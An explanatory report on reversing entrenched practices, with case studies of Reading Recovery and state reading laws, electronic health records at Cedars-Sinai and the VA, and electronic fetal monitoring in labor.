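Reading First paid particular schools to teach differently but left the teacher colleges and publishers mostly alone. Balanced literacy teachers who already included some phonics could reasonably feel that they were complying with the panel. Within a decade, the Education Department had also funded the other side of the argument. In 2010 it awarded Ohio State $55 million to expand Reading Recovery to nearly 90,000 more pupils, according to the Consortium for Policy Research in Education's *i3-Funded Evaluation of Reading Recovery*.

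### What happened to Reading Recovery's pupils

The 2010 grant was not careless, since Reading Recovery had better evidence than most programs and the money came with a large trial. Nearly 7,000 pupils in more than 1,200 schools took part. After 12 to 20 weeks, those assigned to tutoring scored between 0.30 and 0.42 standard deviations higher than those who were not. (An average pupil who gained 0.4 standard deviations would move up to about the 66th percentile.)

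Henry May of the University of Delaware, who led that trial, then followed pupils into third and fourth grade using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people on either side of a cutoff. Teachers in each school tested their first graders and ranked them, then gave the tutoring places to the lowest scorers until the places ran out. In a school with four places, the fourth-lowest child got a tutor and the fifth-lowest did not, though the two probably read about equally well. Any jump in later scores at that cutoff is an estimate of what the tutoring did:

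effect = expected later score just below the cutoff − expected later score just above it

May, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery through 3rd and 4th Grade*, examined state test scores for 9,879 third graders and 6,345 fourth graders. The tutored children scored 0.19 to 0.43 standard deviations below similar children who were not tutored, or about half a grade level to a full grade level.

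May stopped short of calling the program harmful. He thought the children might have missed out on decoding skills, or might have lost their gains because about 40 percent of them got no further help after first grade. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with his finding that tutored children were more likely than the comparison group to get extra help later. That finding also weakens the case for the program's price, which Hanford and Peak put at up to $10,271 per pupil. Supporters had justified the price by saying that successful pupils would need no more support.

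Reading Recovery Council of North America's *Revisiting the Recently Reported Longitudinal Study of Reading Recovery* sets out the program's reply. The council, which promotes the program, makes four objections:

- The study lost track of 75 percent of the original pupils.
- The two groups were not equivalent, because the comparison children were better readers to begin with.
- The researchers ignored the teaching that children received after first grade.
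- British studies have found lasting benefits.

The design allows the groups to differ overall and relies only on their being alike near the cutoff, so the objection about unequal groups is mistaken. May's team also surveyed schools about the extra help that pupils received later, though that would not capture everything about their ordinary lessons. The loss of pupils is a more serious problem, because it would bias the result if, for instance, tutored children who did well were more likely to move to schools outside the data. Losing children at the same rate and for the same reasons on both sides of the cutoff would bias the result less, but with so many missing there is room for doubt.

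*The impact of Reading Recovery three years after intervention*, a British study, favors the program, but it compared only 73 tutored children with 120 others. The American design is most informative about children near the cutoff and least about the very weakest readers, who might have gained more.

The follow-up is good evidence that the first-grade gains did not last, but weaker evidence that the tutoring itself set children back. May presented the results in April 2022, almost twelve years after the grant. An evaluation that stopped at the end of first grade would have supported a much larger expansion.

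### From Mississippi to a national reversal

Mississippi began passing a series of reading laws in 2013. The state retrained its teachers, sent reading coaches to its weakest schools, changed what teacher colleges had to cover, and required schools to hold back third graders who could not read well enough. Its average fourth-grade reading score on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, rose from 209 in 2013 to 219 in 2019. Other states copied these measures. Public pressure grew after the reporter Emily Hanford released *Sold a Story*, a podcast about cueing, in 2022. By August 2026, by Schwartz's count, 43 states and the District of Columbia had adopted laws or policies on evidence-based reading instruction. Supporters call the research behind this instruction, and the movement built on it, the "science of reading."

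Many states have gone further and banned cueing. At least 11 had done so by the end of 2024, according to KBIA (2025), a Missouri radio station, and the Shanker Institute's *Science of Reading Laws* counts at least 17. Alabama's 2026 ban covers teacher preparation programs as well as schools. Ohio's ban is unusually broad and covers any way of teaching reading that relies on "meaning, structure and syntax, and visual cues" (Ohio Revised Code, 2025). A lawyer could argue that this includes a teacher asking a child whether a sentence the child has just sounded out makes sense.

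New York City restricted the teaching materials rather than the method. Its NYC Reads program, which began in 2023, requires elementary schools to choose one of three approved curricula. The city started with some schools and extended the requirement to the rest in fall 2024.

In September 2026 the House passed a bipartisan bill that would give priority to evidence-based instruction in some federal literacy grants (Schwartz, 2026, *Federal 'Science of Reading' Legislation Passes the House*). A broader Senate bill had cleared committee by September 21 but had no date for a vote.

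### The lawsuits

Both sides have gone to court. In October 2023 the Reading Recovery Council sued Ohio, arguing that legislators had violated the state constitution's one-subject limit on bills by putting the ban on cueing in a budget bill. The council also complained that Ohio districts were giving up their memberships, a significant source of its income. Education Week (2023) noted that courts have struggled to define a single subject. The ban was still in Ohio's code in September 2025.

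Two Massachusetts mothers sued Calkins, Fountas, Pinnell and Heinemann in December 2024, accusing them of deceptively marketing their programs as "research-backed." Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case in May 2025 under a doctrine that bars claims of educational malpractice. He reasoned that because the defendants had cited some research, he could not call their marketing false without judging the quality of that research, which courts leave to educators. APM Reports' *Judge scuttles lawsuit over Massachusetts reading curriculum* (2025) cites a review of around 80 malpractice claims against schools over 40 years, of which one succeeded. The docket listed no appeal as of March 2026.

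The ruling leaves districts with little prospect of making the publisher cover the cost of switching programs, so they have to bear it themselves. Heinemann and its authors have also added more phonics to their programs, so a district can keep its supplier and buy the newer edition. This is a cheap replacement but may not do much to end cueing.

### What the change costs

Ohio's budget gives a rough idea of where the money goes. Law Commentary's *Ohio Faces New Lawsuit as State Moves Toward “Science of Reading”* lists the sums:

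| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training teachers | $86 million | 51 percent |
| New materials | $64 million | 38 percent |
| Reading coaches | $18 million | 11 percent |

More than 60 percent of the $168 million was for changing what people know and do, which is the main expense one would expect from Paul David's account of QWERTY. Nearly 72,000 teachers and administrators had finished the training by January 2025. If the whole training budget was spent on them, the training cost about $1,200 per person, not counting their time.

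Only 84 coaches served 93 districts in 2024–25. Coaching is the part of Mississippi's approach that puts someone in the classroom after the training ends, and it costs a state much more to copy than the law or the reading list.

Philadelphia's school district spent about $25 million in pandemic aid on a new reading curriculum, according to Chalkbeat's *New English curriculum shows science of reading's promise* (2024). Teachers accepted the case for the change, and some saw pupils reading better, but they said they had too little training to use the new materials well.

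### Did teaching change?

Schools have changed what they buy. In 2019, 43 percent of teachers from kindergarten to grade 2 said they used Fountas and Pinnell's intervention materials. In fall 2025, 16 percent of teachers from kindergarten to grade 3 used any of the pair's products, according to a survey of more than 1,200 teachers by the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education policy group, and the research organization RAND. The most common program in that survey was UFLI Foundations, a phonics course, which 38 percent used. The two surveys are not directly comparable, but differences in wording alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

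The evidence on teaching itself is less clear:

| Year | Teachers surveyed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Teachers of early readers | 75 percent taught three-cueing |
| 2022 | Pre-K to grade 2 | 61 percent used cueing at least some of the time |
| 2025 | Kindergarten to grade 3 | 32 percent favored cueing or valued it equally with phonics |

Part of the fall after 2022 may come from the change in the survey question, since a teacher can favor phonics and still use cueing. But about four in five teachers in the 2025 survey said that when a child got stuck on a word, they would first help the child break it into parts. All of these results are self-reported, and 82 percent of the 2025 group had recently had training that taught them which answer was right. Classroom observations would give better evidence, as they did for Reading First.

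Teachers also keep using old materials. More than 90 percent of the teachers in the 2025 survey used more than one curriculum, and 44 percent used four or more. *How the Science of Reading Is Reshaping Teaching* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes John Humphries, a Wisconsin administrator who watched a teacher bring out a resource that the district had asked its staff to give up. Such materials, he said, "get into the hands of teachers, and they stay there." In New York City, where schools had to switch curricula, Susan Neuman of New York University found teachers blending new methods with old ones.

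The laws' own contribution is even harder to judge. Education Week (2024) reported a study in which teachers were equally likely to work often on foundational skills whether or not their state had a reading law. RAND's analysis of a spring 2024 survey found more evidence-based practice in states with stronger laws, but many teachers were still using weak materials alongside better ones. Both studies looked at a single point in time, and states that pass strong laws may differ in other ways. David Griffith, a co-author of the Fordham report, said that training, licensing exams and new curricula were all "helping on the margins."

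Change in the teacher colleges may matter more in the long run, because it reaches teachers before they form habits. The National Council on Teacher Quality, a nonprofit, gives an A to training programs that cover all five of the panel's elements and no discredited methods. Of the programs it graded, 26 percent earned an A in 2023 and 53 percent in 2026. The council and Fordham both support this kind of reform, so their standards are part of the dispute. A course syllabus also doesn't show how a program's graduates teach.

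### The critics' case

Some critics of the new laws defend balanced literacy, while others accept phonics but think legislators have handled it badly. Andy Johnson belongs to the International Literacy Educators Coalition, which is campaigning against the federal bills. In *Ask the U.S. Senate to Halt Federal “Science of Reading” Mandates*, Johnson (2026) argues that a body of research cannot serve as a compliance standard because it changes, contains disagreements and applies differently to different learners. He also says the bills offer no reliable way to judge whether a whole curriculum is "aligned" with the research. The reading researcher Timothy Shanahan has also called the federal effort too sloppy to work.

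Paul Thomas of Furman University sees the movement as the latest in a long series of claimed reading crises. He also quotes a 2025 review by Rowe and Thrailkill, which found a pattern of misreading and selectively citing research in LETRS, the most common training course. If the review is right, states have paid to replace one set of poorly supported claims with another, though the course could still be better than cueing.

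The move away from cueing could also narrow reading instruction to phonics. Tiffany Hogan, who directs a speech and language literacy lab in Boston, says reading science covers language comprehension as well as reading words. In the Fordham survey, 84 percent of recently trained teachers said their training had given phonics some or a lot of attention, and smaller shares said the same of comprehension and vocabulary. Reading First illustrates the risk, since it improved decoding but not comprehension. That result is a reason to add to phonics instruction rather than return to cueing.

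The strongest doubts concern test scores. Mississippi's gains came from a package of changes, so they can't show what phonics did on its own, and holding children back raises fourth-grade averages by itself. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of a state's third graders would score 160 in fourth grade and the rest 220, for an average of 214. In the first year that schools hold back the weakest tenth, only the others take the fourth-grade test, and the average rises to 220. A year later the retained children take it too, one year older. If the extra year lifts their scores to 180, the average settles at 216.

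In this example retention produces a 6-point jump and a lasting gain of 2 points, compared with Mississippi's 10. Retention probably explains some of the state's improvement but not most of it, though the real share depends on how many children schools held back and how much they gained. Those gains may not last. Education Week (2022) described research that found some short-term benefits from retention but no effect, or sometimes a negative one, later on.

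Results elsewhere look worse, but they may be too early to show the effects of the new laws. CSG Midwest (2026), a regional organization of state governments, reports that average fourth-grade reading scores have fallen in every Midwestern state since at least 2019, apart from a 3-point rise in Indiana between 2022 and 2024. Those years include the pandemic school closures, and the latest scores date from early 2024. Indiana, Ohio and Wisconsin passed their main laws only in 2023, and Ohio gave its districts until the 2024–25 school year to comply.

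## Electronic health records at Cedars-Sinai and the US veterans' hospitals

An electronic health record holds a patient's notes, test results, medications and vital signs. In a modern hospital, staff also use it to give one another most of their instructions, so a ward can't quietly drop it the way a teacher can go back to old textbooks. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles did stop using computerized ordering in 2003, within months of introducing it. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began replacing its hospitals' record system in 2017, stopped for three years, and then resumed at a faster pace.

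When a hospital doctor orders an antibiotic on the computer for a woman with pneumonia, the software compares the dose with a standard range, checks for allergies and interactions with her other drugs, and displays a warning if it finds a problem. The order then appears in the pharmacy, where a pharmacist approves it, and on the ward, where a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. Her blood results go into the same electronic record. When she leaves, the billing office uses the list of her tests and treatments to charge her insurer.

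Computerized physician order entry is the part of the system that takes the doctor's instructions. California HealthCare Foundation's *A Primer On Physician Order Entry* explains that its benefits come from giving doctors relevant information as they order, which a paper form can't do. With paper orders, the doctor would fill out a sheet, a clerk would pass it to the pharmacy, and a nurse would copy it onto a medication chart. Each time an order is copied, someone can make a mistake or notice an earlier one.

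### Three months at Cedars-Sinai

Hospitals became interested in computerized ordering after 1999, when the Institute of Medicine concluded that avoidable errors killed up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. A 2000 California law required the state's hospitals to have formal plans for cutting medication errors by January 2005. Most hospitals that wanted an ordering system bought one, but Cedars-Sinai, the largest private hospital in the western United States, built its own. It launched the system, called Patient Care Expert, in October 2002.

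By late January the hospital had suspended the system. Doctors complained that it endangered patients and took too much work, according to Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003). DocNotes' *Cedars Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003) quotes the cardiologist Mark Urman as saying it was "presenting too many safety issues in the care of our patients," and reports that he wanted it put on hold until the hospital could improve it. The Hospitalist's *Blessing or Curse?* describes the episode as a full-blown staff rebellion.

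Cedars-Sinai's order-entry software was clunky and slow, and only a fraction of the 2,000 doctors entitled to treat patients at the hospital had helped to develop it, according to a Washington Post story quoted in LinuxMedNews' *WP* (2005). Any such system would have brought some extra work. The California HealthCare Foundation noted that entering orders takes doctors longer than writing them, and that a change in ordering also affects nursing units and supporting departments. eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004) reported that the hospital's own review found problems in clinical and administrative work. The problems included admissions, the movement of patients through the hospital, and billing, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*.

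The paper process was not safe either. NBC News' *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper* describes a veteran doctor who had for decades prescribed ten times the proper dose of one drug. The nurses knew and corrected it every time. When he typed the same order into the computer, the system flagged the error. The paper process had depended on a check that appeared in no manual, so people designing software from the official procedure would not have known about it.

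Research from other hospitals suggests that the doctors could have been right about safety. Han and colleagues (2005) studied children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital and found that the death rate rose from 2.8 to 6.6 percent after the hospital introduced a commercial ordering system. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that deaths fell by about a fifth at a California children's hospital after a similar change. Each study compared one hospital with its own past, so other changes could explain part of either result. But the results make it plausible that the outcome depends heavily on how a hospital introduces the system, and Cedars-Sinai introduced its system badly.

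Cedars-Sinai could return to paper orders because it still had everything it needed. Every doctor and nurse had used them three months earlier, the clerks and forms were still there, and the pharmacy and laboratory had dealt with paper for decades. Other hospitals put no pressure on it to keep computerized ordering, since hardly any had it. California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* reported that in 2004 less than 1 percent of private hospitals met the standard set by the Leapfrog Group, an organization of employers. The standard required 75 percent of a hospital's doctors to order electronically. Cedars-Sinai's doctors also had leverage because many ran independent practices and could have taken their patients to other hospitals.

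Cedars-Sinai stopped electronic ordering even though it had spent about $35 million on the system, more than four times the $7.9 million that a 2003 study estimated for an average-sized hospital. It kept working on other parts of the system. By 2013 its doctors were again placing orders electronically, this time in a commercial record system, as doctors in most American hospitals were by then.

### How federal money made electronic records the norm

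Most hospitals made that change after Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009 as part of its response to the recession. *Use of Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals* (Jha et al., 2009) had found that only 1.5 percent of hospitals had a comprehensive electronic record and another 7.6 percent had a basic one. By 2015, 84 percent had at least a basic record, according to a federal survey.

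HITECH paid hospitals that could show "meaningful use" of an approved system, and using it for some medication orders was one of the conditions. Under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, a hospital's first-year payment was

(base of $2 million + $200 for each eligible discharge) × Medicare's share of its patients

Each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in a year added $200 to a base of $2 million. A hospital with 11,149 discharges had 10,000 eligible ones, which brought its total to $4 million. If Medicare covered half of its patients, it received half of that total, $2 million, in the first year. The payment then fell by $500,000 each year, so the hospital would collect $5 million over four years. That would have covered more than half, but not all, of the cost of an average installation at 2003 prices. From 2015, Medicare also gave smaller annual payment increases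 to hospitals that did not comply.

Some hospitals, such as rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, did not qualify for the money, and Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) used them as a comparison group. Annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among the others. The difference between those two increases, about 8 points a year, is a reasonable estimate of the law's effect, although rehabilitation hospitals might have bought fewer systems whatever Congress offered them.

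A hospital that withdrew its system in 2016, as Cedars-Sinai did in 2003, would have lost income as well as convenience. HITECH had replaced local choice with a standard for using electronic records and tied payments to meeting it. As staff came to rely on the new systems, they also got less practice working without them.

### What a return to paper does now

Ransomware attacks regularly force hospitals to return to paper for days or weeks, though no large American hospital has recently chosen to do so permanently. Intruders lock a hospital's computers and demand payment to release them, so staff use paper orders, telephone calls and messengers instead.

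*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with Medicare claims. The number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients in a hospital normally died there, compared with about 4 in 100 of those already in the hospital when an attack began. Because these patients had arrived before the attack, ambulances taking healthier patients elsewhere can't explain the increase.

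The damage also reaches hospitals whose own computers still work. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two San Diego emergency departments during a month-long attack on a neighboring hospital group in 2021. They compared the four weeks before the attack with its first four weeks.

| At the two neighboring emergency departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals over four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 |
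| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |

Shorter outages show which parts of the work fail. Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 safety reports and found 76 that described a problem during a period when the electronic record was down. Nearly half involved laboratory orders and results, often because staff had trouble matching a sample to a patient or getting a result to the right person. In 35 of the 76 cases the hospital either had no backup procedure for the task or did not follow it. In only 21 had staff carried out the procedure successfully. (People file reports when something goes wrong, so this says little about how often a backup works.)

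Brief outages seem to do less harm. Harrison and colleagues (2019) found that surgical patients whose operations coincided with an outage of an hour or more had somewhat longer operations and hospital stays but were no more likely to die within 30 days.

A ransomware attack comes without warning and can disable laboratory machines, scanners and phones along with the record. A hospital that planned its return to paper would print forms, hire clerks and train people first, and would probably avoid much of this harm. But a hospital under attack can postpone routine work until its systems come back, which a hospital that had given up computers permanently could not do. Although the studies don't show that a planned withdrawal would be deadly, they show that a hospital can no longer withdraw in a few weeks, as Cedars-Sinai did, and would have to rebuild its paper process before relying on it.

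### The VA's fourth attempt

The VA's own electronic record system, VistA, long predates HITECH. It has run for more than 30 years and serves a network with more than 9 million patients. VistA is costly to maintain and does not exchange records well with outside hospitals or the military, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), a statement to Congress by an official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs. The VA had begun three earlier efforts to modernize VistA since 2001. It abandoned all three because of poor planning, high costs and features that were never delivered, and each time its hospitals kept using VistA.

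In June 2017 the VA chose to replace its electronic health record system with the commercial one that the Department of Defense was already installing. The VA wanted to keep one record for each person from enlistment through old age. It signed a contract in May 2018 with the vendor, Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022.

The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020. The VA paused in 2021 to review the program, then added four sites in Washington, Ohio and Oregon between March and June 2022.

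The most serious early fault was that the software lost orders. When it could not match a Spokane clinician's order for a scan or specialist appointment to a destination, it sent the order to a holding area called the unknown queue. It did not alert the clinician, and the staff who should have acted on the order never saw it. The VA's Office of Inspector General (2022), in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm*, counted more than 11,000 such orders by June 2021. VA reviewers linked them to 149 cases of harm, most of them minor.

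A patient in Columbus, Ohio, missed a mental health appointment in 2022. Because of a scheduling error in the new system, staff did not make the required attempts to rebook it. The patient later died of an overdose. The inspector general concluded in 2024 that the error and poor mental health care had both contributed to the death.

Staff remained unhappy well into the pause, after more than a year of repairs. Legis1 reports that GAO interviewed 71 users in 2023 and 2024, and 58 said the system had increased or greatly increased risks to patients. In a VA survey in September 2024, only 13 percent of respondents agreed that it made them as efficient as possible. GAO chose which users to interview, so its result can't be generalized to all staff, and neither result comes with a comparable figure for VistA.

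### Why the VA could pause

In April 2023 the VA halted further installations to concentrate on the five hospitals that already had the system. It made one exception, a center in North Chicago that it runs jointly with the Defense Department, which switched in March 2024. The VA announced in December 2024 that it would resume installations, and the next hospitals switched in April 2026.

Pausing was fairly easy because the VA had installed the system one hospital at a time. At the pause, 5 of about 170 sites were using the new system and the rest were still running VistA, with staff who knew it and technicians who maintained it. Canada's federal government, by contrast, removed its old payroll arrangements before the replacement, Phoenix, worked. The VA also used the pause to renegotiate its contract, replacing a five-year term with one-year terms that let it leave each year.

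GAO found in March 2025 that during the pause the VA had improved patient safety and pharmacy functions, resolved trouble tickets faster and made the system run better. About 1,800 requests to change the system's setup were still waiting in February 2025. The VA once expected to finish the nationwide rollout by 2028, according to a VA press release, but its target is now 2031.

The halt left the new system in place at the five hospitals that had already switched. Staff in Spokane kept using the system that had lost their orders, because their patients' recent records were in it and the VA had rebuilt the hospital's daily work around it. A pause stops a technology from spreading, which is much easier than removing it. But at those five hospitals, the benefit to staff and patients depended entirely on how quickly the VA could repair the system.

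### Why it did not go back to VistA

In January 2023 Matt Rosendale, a Montana Republican, introduced a bill to end the VA's new records program and return the converted hospitals to VistA, but Congress did not pass it. Will (2026) reported in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* that Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, told VA officials in 2026 that he would like them to sever the contract.

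A rough calculation suggests that cost alone did not favor finishing the rollout. Harris put the program's commitments at about $13.84 billion by March 2025, of which $5.85 billion was for the record contract and the rest was for networks, program management and the health service's own costs. The VA told members of Congress in September 2025 that the rollout would cost a total of $37.2 billion through 2031. If that total includes the money already committed, finishing would cost about another $23 billion. GAO reported in 2019 that VistA had cost about $2.3 billion over three years, or about $760 million a year. At that rate, $23 billion would keep VistA running for about 30 years.

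That sum is incomplete. Keeping VistA for another thirty years would leave the VA with its old problems, and modernizing it would cost extra, as the three failed attempts suggest. Hospitals would have needed some of the new wiring and networks in any case. But the sum also excludes the cost of maintaining the new system. The argument for finishing therefore depends on how much better the new system will be.

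Much of that argument concerns the Defense Department. It finished installing the same system in March 2024, so a VA that returned to VistA would have to go back to exchanging and reconciling records between two systems. Offices had a similar reason to stay with QWERTY. Easier exchange benefits people moving from military to veterans' care, but it is less clear how much of that benefit requires a shared product, because hospitals with different vendors exchange records too. Harris says only that VistA does not "optimally support" such exchanges.

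In November 2026, Doug Collins, the VA secretary, made a blunter case for continuing. *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't have an option. This is what we use now." He challenged Congress to explain why veterans should go without the kind of electronic record that every other hospital has. But veterans already had an electronic record in VistA, the alternative to Oracle's system, and his critics had not proposed leaving them without one.

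### The restart

The VA's better argument is that the new system now works. It installed the system at 13 sites in six months of 2026, after taking nearly three and a half years to install it at the first six sites.

| When | New sites | Where |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to March 2024 | 6 | Washington, Ohio, Oregon, Illinois |
| April 2026 | 4 | Michigan |
| By early June 2026 | 4 | Ohio and Kentucky |
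| August 2026 | 3 | Indiana |
| October 2026 | 2 | Alaska and Ohio |
| 2027 (planned) | 26 | |

Collins credited much of the improvement to standardizing about 90 percent of the product across sites, whereas earlier sites had many customizations of their own. He said the two October launches had no problems. In August he said his biggest problem was hospital directors asking to move up the list, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *VA proposes expanding Oracle Health contract past $10B ceiling*. They were keen to share records with other VA hospitals and outside providers. If the directors are asking of their own accord, their requests are a meaningful sign, since they would have to deal with the consequences of a bad launch.

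GAO's testimony of November 18, 2026, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, gives the program some support. According to VA officials, the four Michigan hospitals are generally meeting their performance targets, which the officials take to mean the hospitals can serve veterans about as well as before. GAO also reported that the VA had not fully implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2020, down from 14 in August. But the VA still had no complete schedule covering all the work, and had not finished its survey of user satisfaction.

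That survey matters because users noticed the early failures first. Serving veterans about as well as before is also a modest result for such an expensive program, though a reasonable target for the first months after a switch. Collins himself acknowledged in the spring that the original sites still had problems, Nextgov reported in *EHR restart was 'phenomenal' despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026). He promised to go back and fix them. Graham (2026) reported in *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system* that the association asked in the fall for a pause, with independent safety reviews and repairs at the existing sites before any more hospitals switched.

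Switching several hospitals at once is also a worry. Neil Evans, who was running the program, told a December 2025 hearing that it was more efficient and let sites share what they learned, Healthcare Dive reported. Harris replied that testing four sites together would take a tremendous amount of resources, and that handling problems at several places at once was risky. The 2026 launches went better than her warning might have suggested. But with larger groups, the VA still learns less from one group before it commits to the next, and it took months to discover the unknown queue in Spokane.

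### The rising price

In August 2026 the VA raised the spending ceiling on its Oracle contract from about $10 billion to $27 billion and extended the contract through May 2031, according to GovCon Wire's *VA Expands Oracle EHR Modernization Contract By Nearly $17B*. Estimates for the whole program are larger because they include the VA's own costs, and they cover different periods.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
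|---|---|---|
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 2022 | $49.8 billion | 13 years of installation and 15 years of upkeep |
| VA, September 2026 | About $48 billion | $37 billion for installation through 2031, $11 billion for upkeep |
| VA, November 2026 | $56.5 billion | The program as a whole |

Oliverio (2026) reported in *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* that federal auditors were still waiting for the records behind the $56.5 billion figure. Without those records, nobody outside the VA can tell how much of the increase comes from new work and how much from the old work costing more.

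*Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Oracle's chief executive, Mike Sicilia, attributed the higher ceiling to an expanded scope. In 2022 he had told senators that the company would absorb the cost of fixing performance and workflow problems above the original $10 billion. The VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, knew of that statement but could not explain how the new contract reflected it, according to MOAA's *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion*. In its contract documents, the VA blames unanticipated complexities, extensive customization for individual sites and other factors, which sound at least partly like the problems Sicilia had described.

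When the VA negotiated the new ceiling, it had already resumed installations and told Congress it would finish by 2031, so it could not easily threaten to leave. If the 2027 schedule holds, 45 of about 170 sites will be using Oracle's system by the end of that year. To meet its target, the VA would then have to convert the other 125 at a rate of more than 30 a year. Hospitals that have not yet converted will still have VistA, so the VA could stop installations again without asking any of them to change.

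## Fetal monitoring and blood-sugar control in hospitals

Hospitals also struggle to give up practices that, unlike the VA's new record system, involve no vendor or multibillion-dollar contract, even after research has found evidence against them. Since the 1970s, trials have found that monitoring a baby's heartbeat electronically throughout labor has little benefit for healthy women and leads to more cesareans, yet nearly nine in ten American women in labor have it. In intensive care, a large trial found in 2009 that holding patients' blood sugar in a narrow range led to more deaths. Almost four years later, American units showed little sign of having stopped the practice.

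### Two ways to follow a baby's heartbeat

Each contraction briefly reduces the oxygen that reaches a baby. Healthy babies cope with this, but a long shortage can cause brain damage or death, and changes in the baby's heart rate may be a warning sign.

Continuous electronic fetal monitoring uses two sensors strapped to the mother's abdomen. One picks up the baby's heartbeat by ultrasound and the other detects contractions. A machine draws both as lines on paper or a screen, and many hospitals also show this trace at the nurses' station. The straps make it harder for the mother to move around.

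The alternative is intermittent auscultation, or listening at intervals. A nurse or midwife holds a special stethoscope or a handheld ultrasound device to the abdomen and counts heartbeats from the peak of a contraction until shortly after it ends. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* (Ostrem-Niemcewicz, Holm and Kane Low, 2026) recommends doing this every 15 to 30 minutes in active labor and every 5 to 15 minutes in the final stage.

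Suppose a nurse counts a fetal heart rate of 140 beats a minute, which is normal. At the next check, she hears the rate drop after a contraction. She listens again, and if she still suspects a problem, she puts the woman on the monitor. A monitor running from the start would have detected the drop sooner and shown its exact shape.

That extra detail is less useful than it sounds. *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), the current guideline from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, warns that experts often disagree about what a trace shows and that many alarms are false. It sorts traces into normal, abnormal and a broad indeterminate group in between. In one small study it cites, only 12 percent of babies with too much acid in their blood, a sign of oxygen shortage, had an abnormal trace.

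### How the monitor spread

Edward Hon, a doctor at Yale, described a heart-rate monitor in 1960, and hospitals began buying such machines in large numbers at the end of the decade. The article *The Ethics of Teaching Physicians Electronic Fetal Monitoring* objects that Hon introduced his machine without clinical trials and that he and his colleagues did not disclose their stake in the company that made it.

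Doctors had good reasons to like the fetal monitor. According to Thacker (1989), in *The Impact of Technology Assessment and Medical Malpractice on the Diffusion*, it was fairly easy to learn, changed doctors' routines very little, and replaced a method that depended on nurses' skill. By 1976, 278 of 279 hospital programs that trained obstetricians were using the monitor.

National figures on fetal monitoring start with the births of 1980. Placek, Keppel and colleagues later analyzed these in *Electronic Fetal Monitoring in Relation to Cesarean Section Delivery*, using a survey that asked hospitals about 9,941 live births. *Trends in the Attendant, Place, and Timing of Births* (Curtin and Park, 1999) used birth certificates, which tend to underreport procedures. *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, covers some of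 the other years.

| Year | Share of US births with electronic monitoring | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 48 percent | Placek and colleagues |
| 1988 | 62 percent | AAFP |
| 1992 | 74 percent | AAFP |
| 1997 | 83 percent | Curtin and Park |
| 2002 | 85 percent | AAFP |
| 2025 guideline | Nearly 90 percent | ACOG |

The last figure comes from a study more than ten years old, so present use may differ somewhat.

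Researchers had published four randomized trials of electronic fetal monitoring by 1979, which together showed little or no benefit, and they published five more by 1987. Use of the monitors nearly doubled after the first unfavorable evidence appeared. In 1979 an expert panel convened by the National Institutes of Health concluded that listening to the fetal heart was acceptable in all pregnancies. The panel's conclusion had no more visible effect on the use of monitors than the National Reading Panel had on balanced literacy two decades later.

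### What the trials found

*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical trials, covers 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve of the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening. The table gives risk ratios, which are the risk with monitoring divided by the risk with listening. If the range includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference between the two methods.

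| Outcome | Trials | Women | Risk ratio | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 9 | 32,386 | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 |
| Death of the baby during or soon after labor | 11 | 33,513 | 0.86 | 0.59–1.23 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 13,252 | 1.75 | 0.84–3.63 |
| Cesarean | 11 | 18,861 | 1.63 | 1.29–2.07 |
| Delivery with instruments such as forceps | 10 | 18,615 | 1.15 | 1.01–1.33 |

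Monitoring halved the number of seizures, but seizures were rare, at about one in 500 births. If the two groups were about equal in size, the rates were roughly 2.7 seizures per 1,000 births with listening and 1.3 with monitoring. If 100 of every 1,000 women would have a cesarean with listening, monitoring would add 63 by Cochrane's ratio. A 2021 review of 33 trials, which ACOG also cites, found a smaller gap in emergency cesareans that would add about 20. Monitoring would then lead to between 15 and 47 extra cesareans for each seizure prevented.

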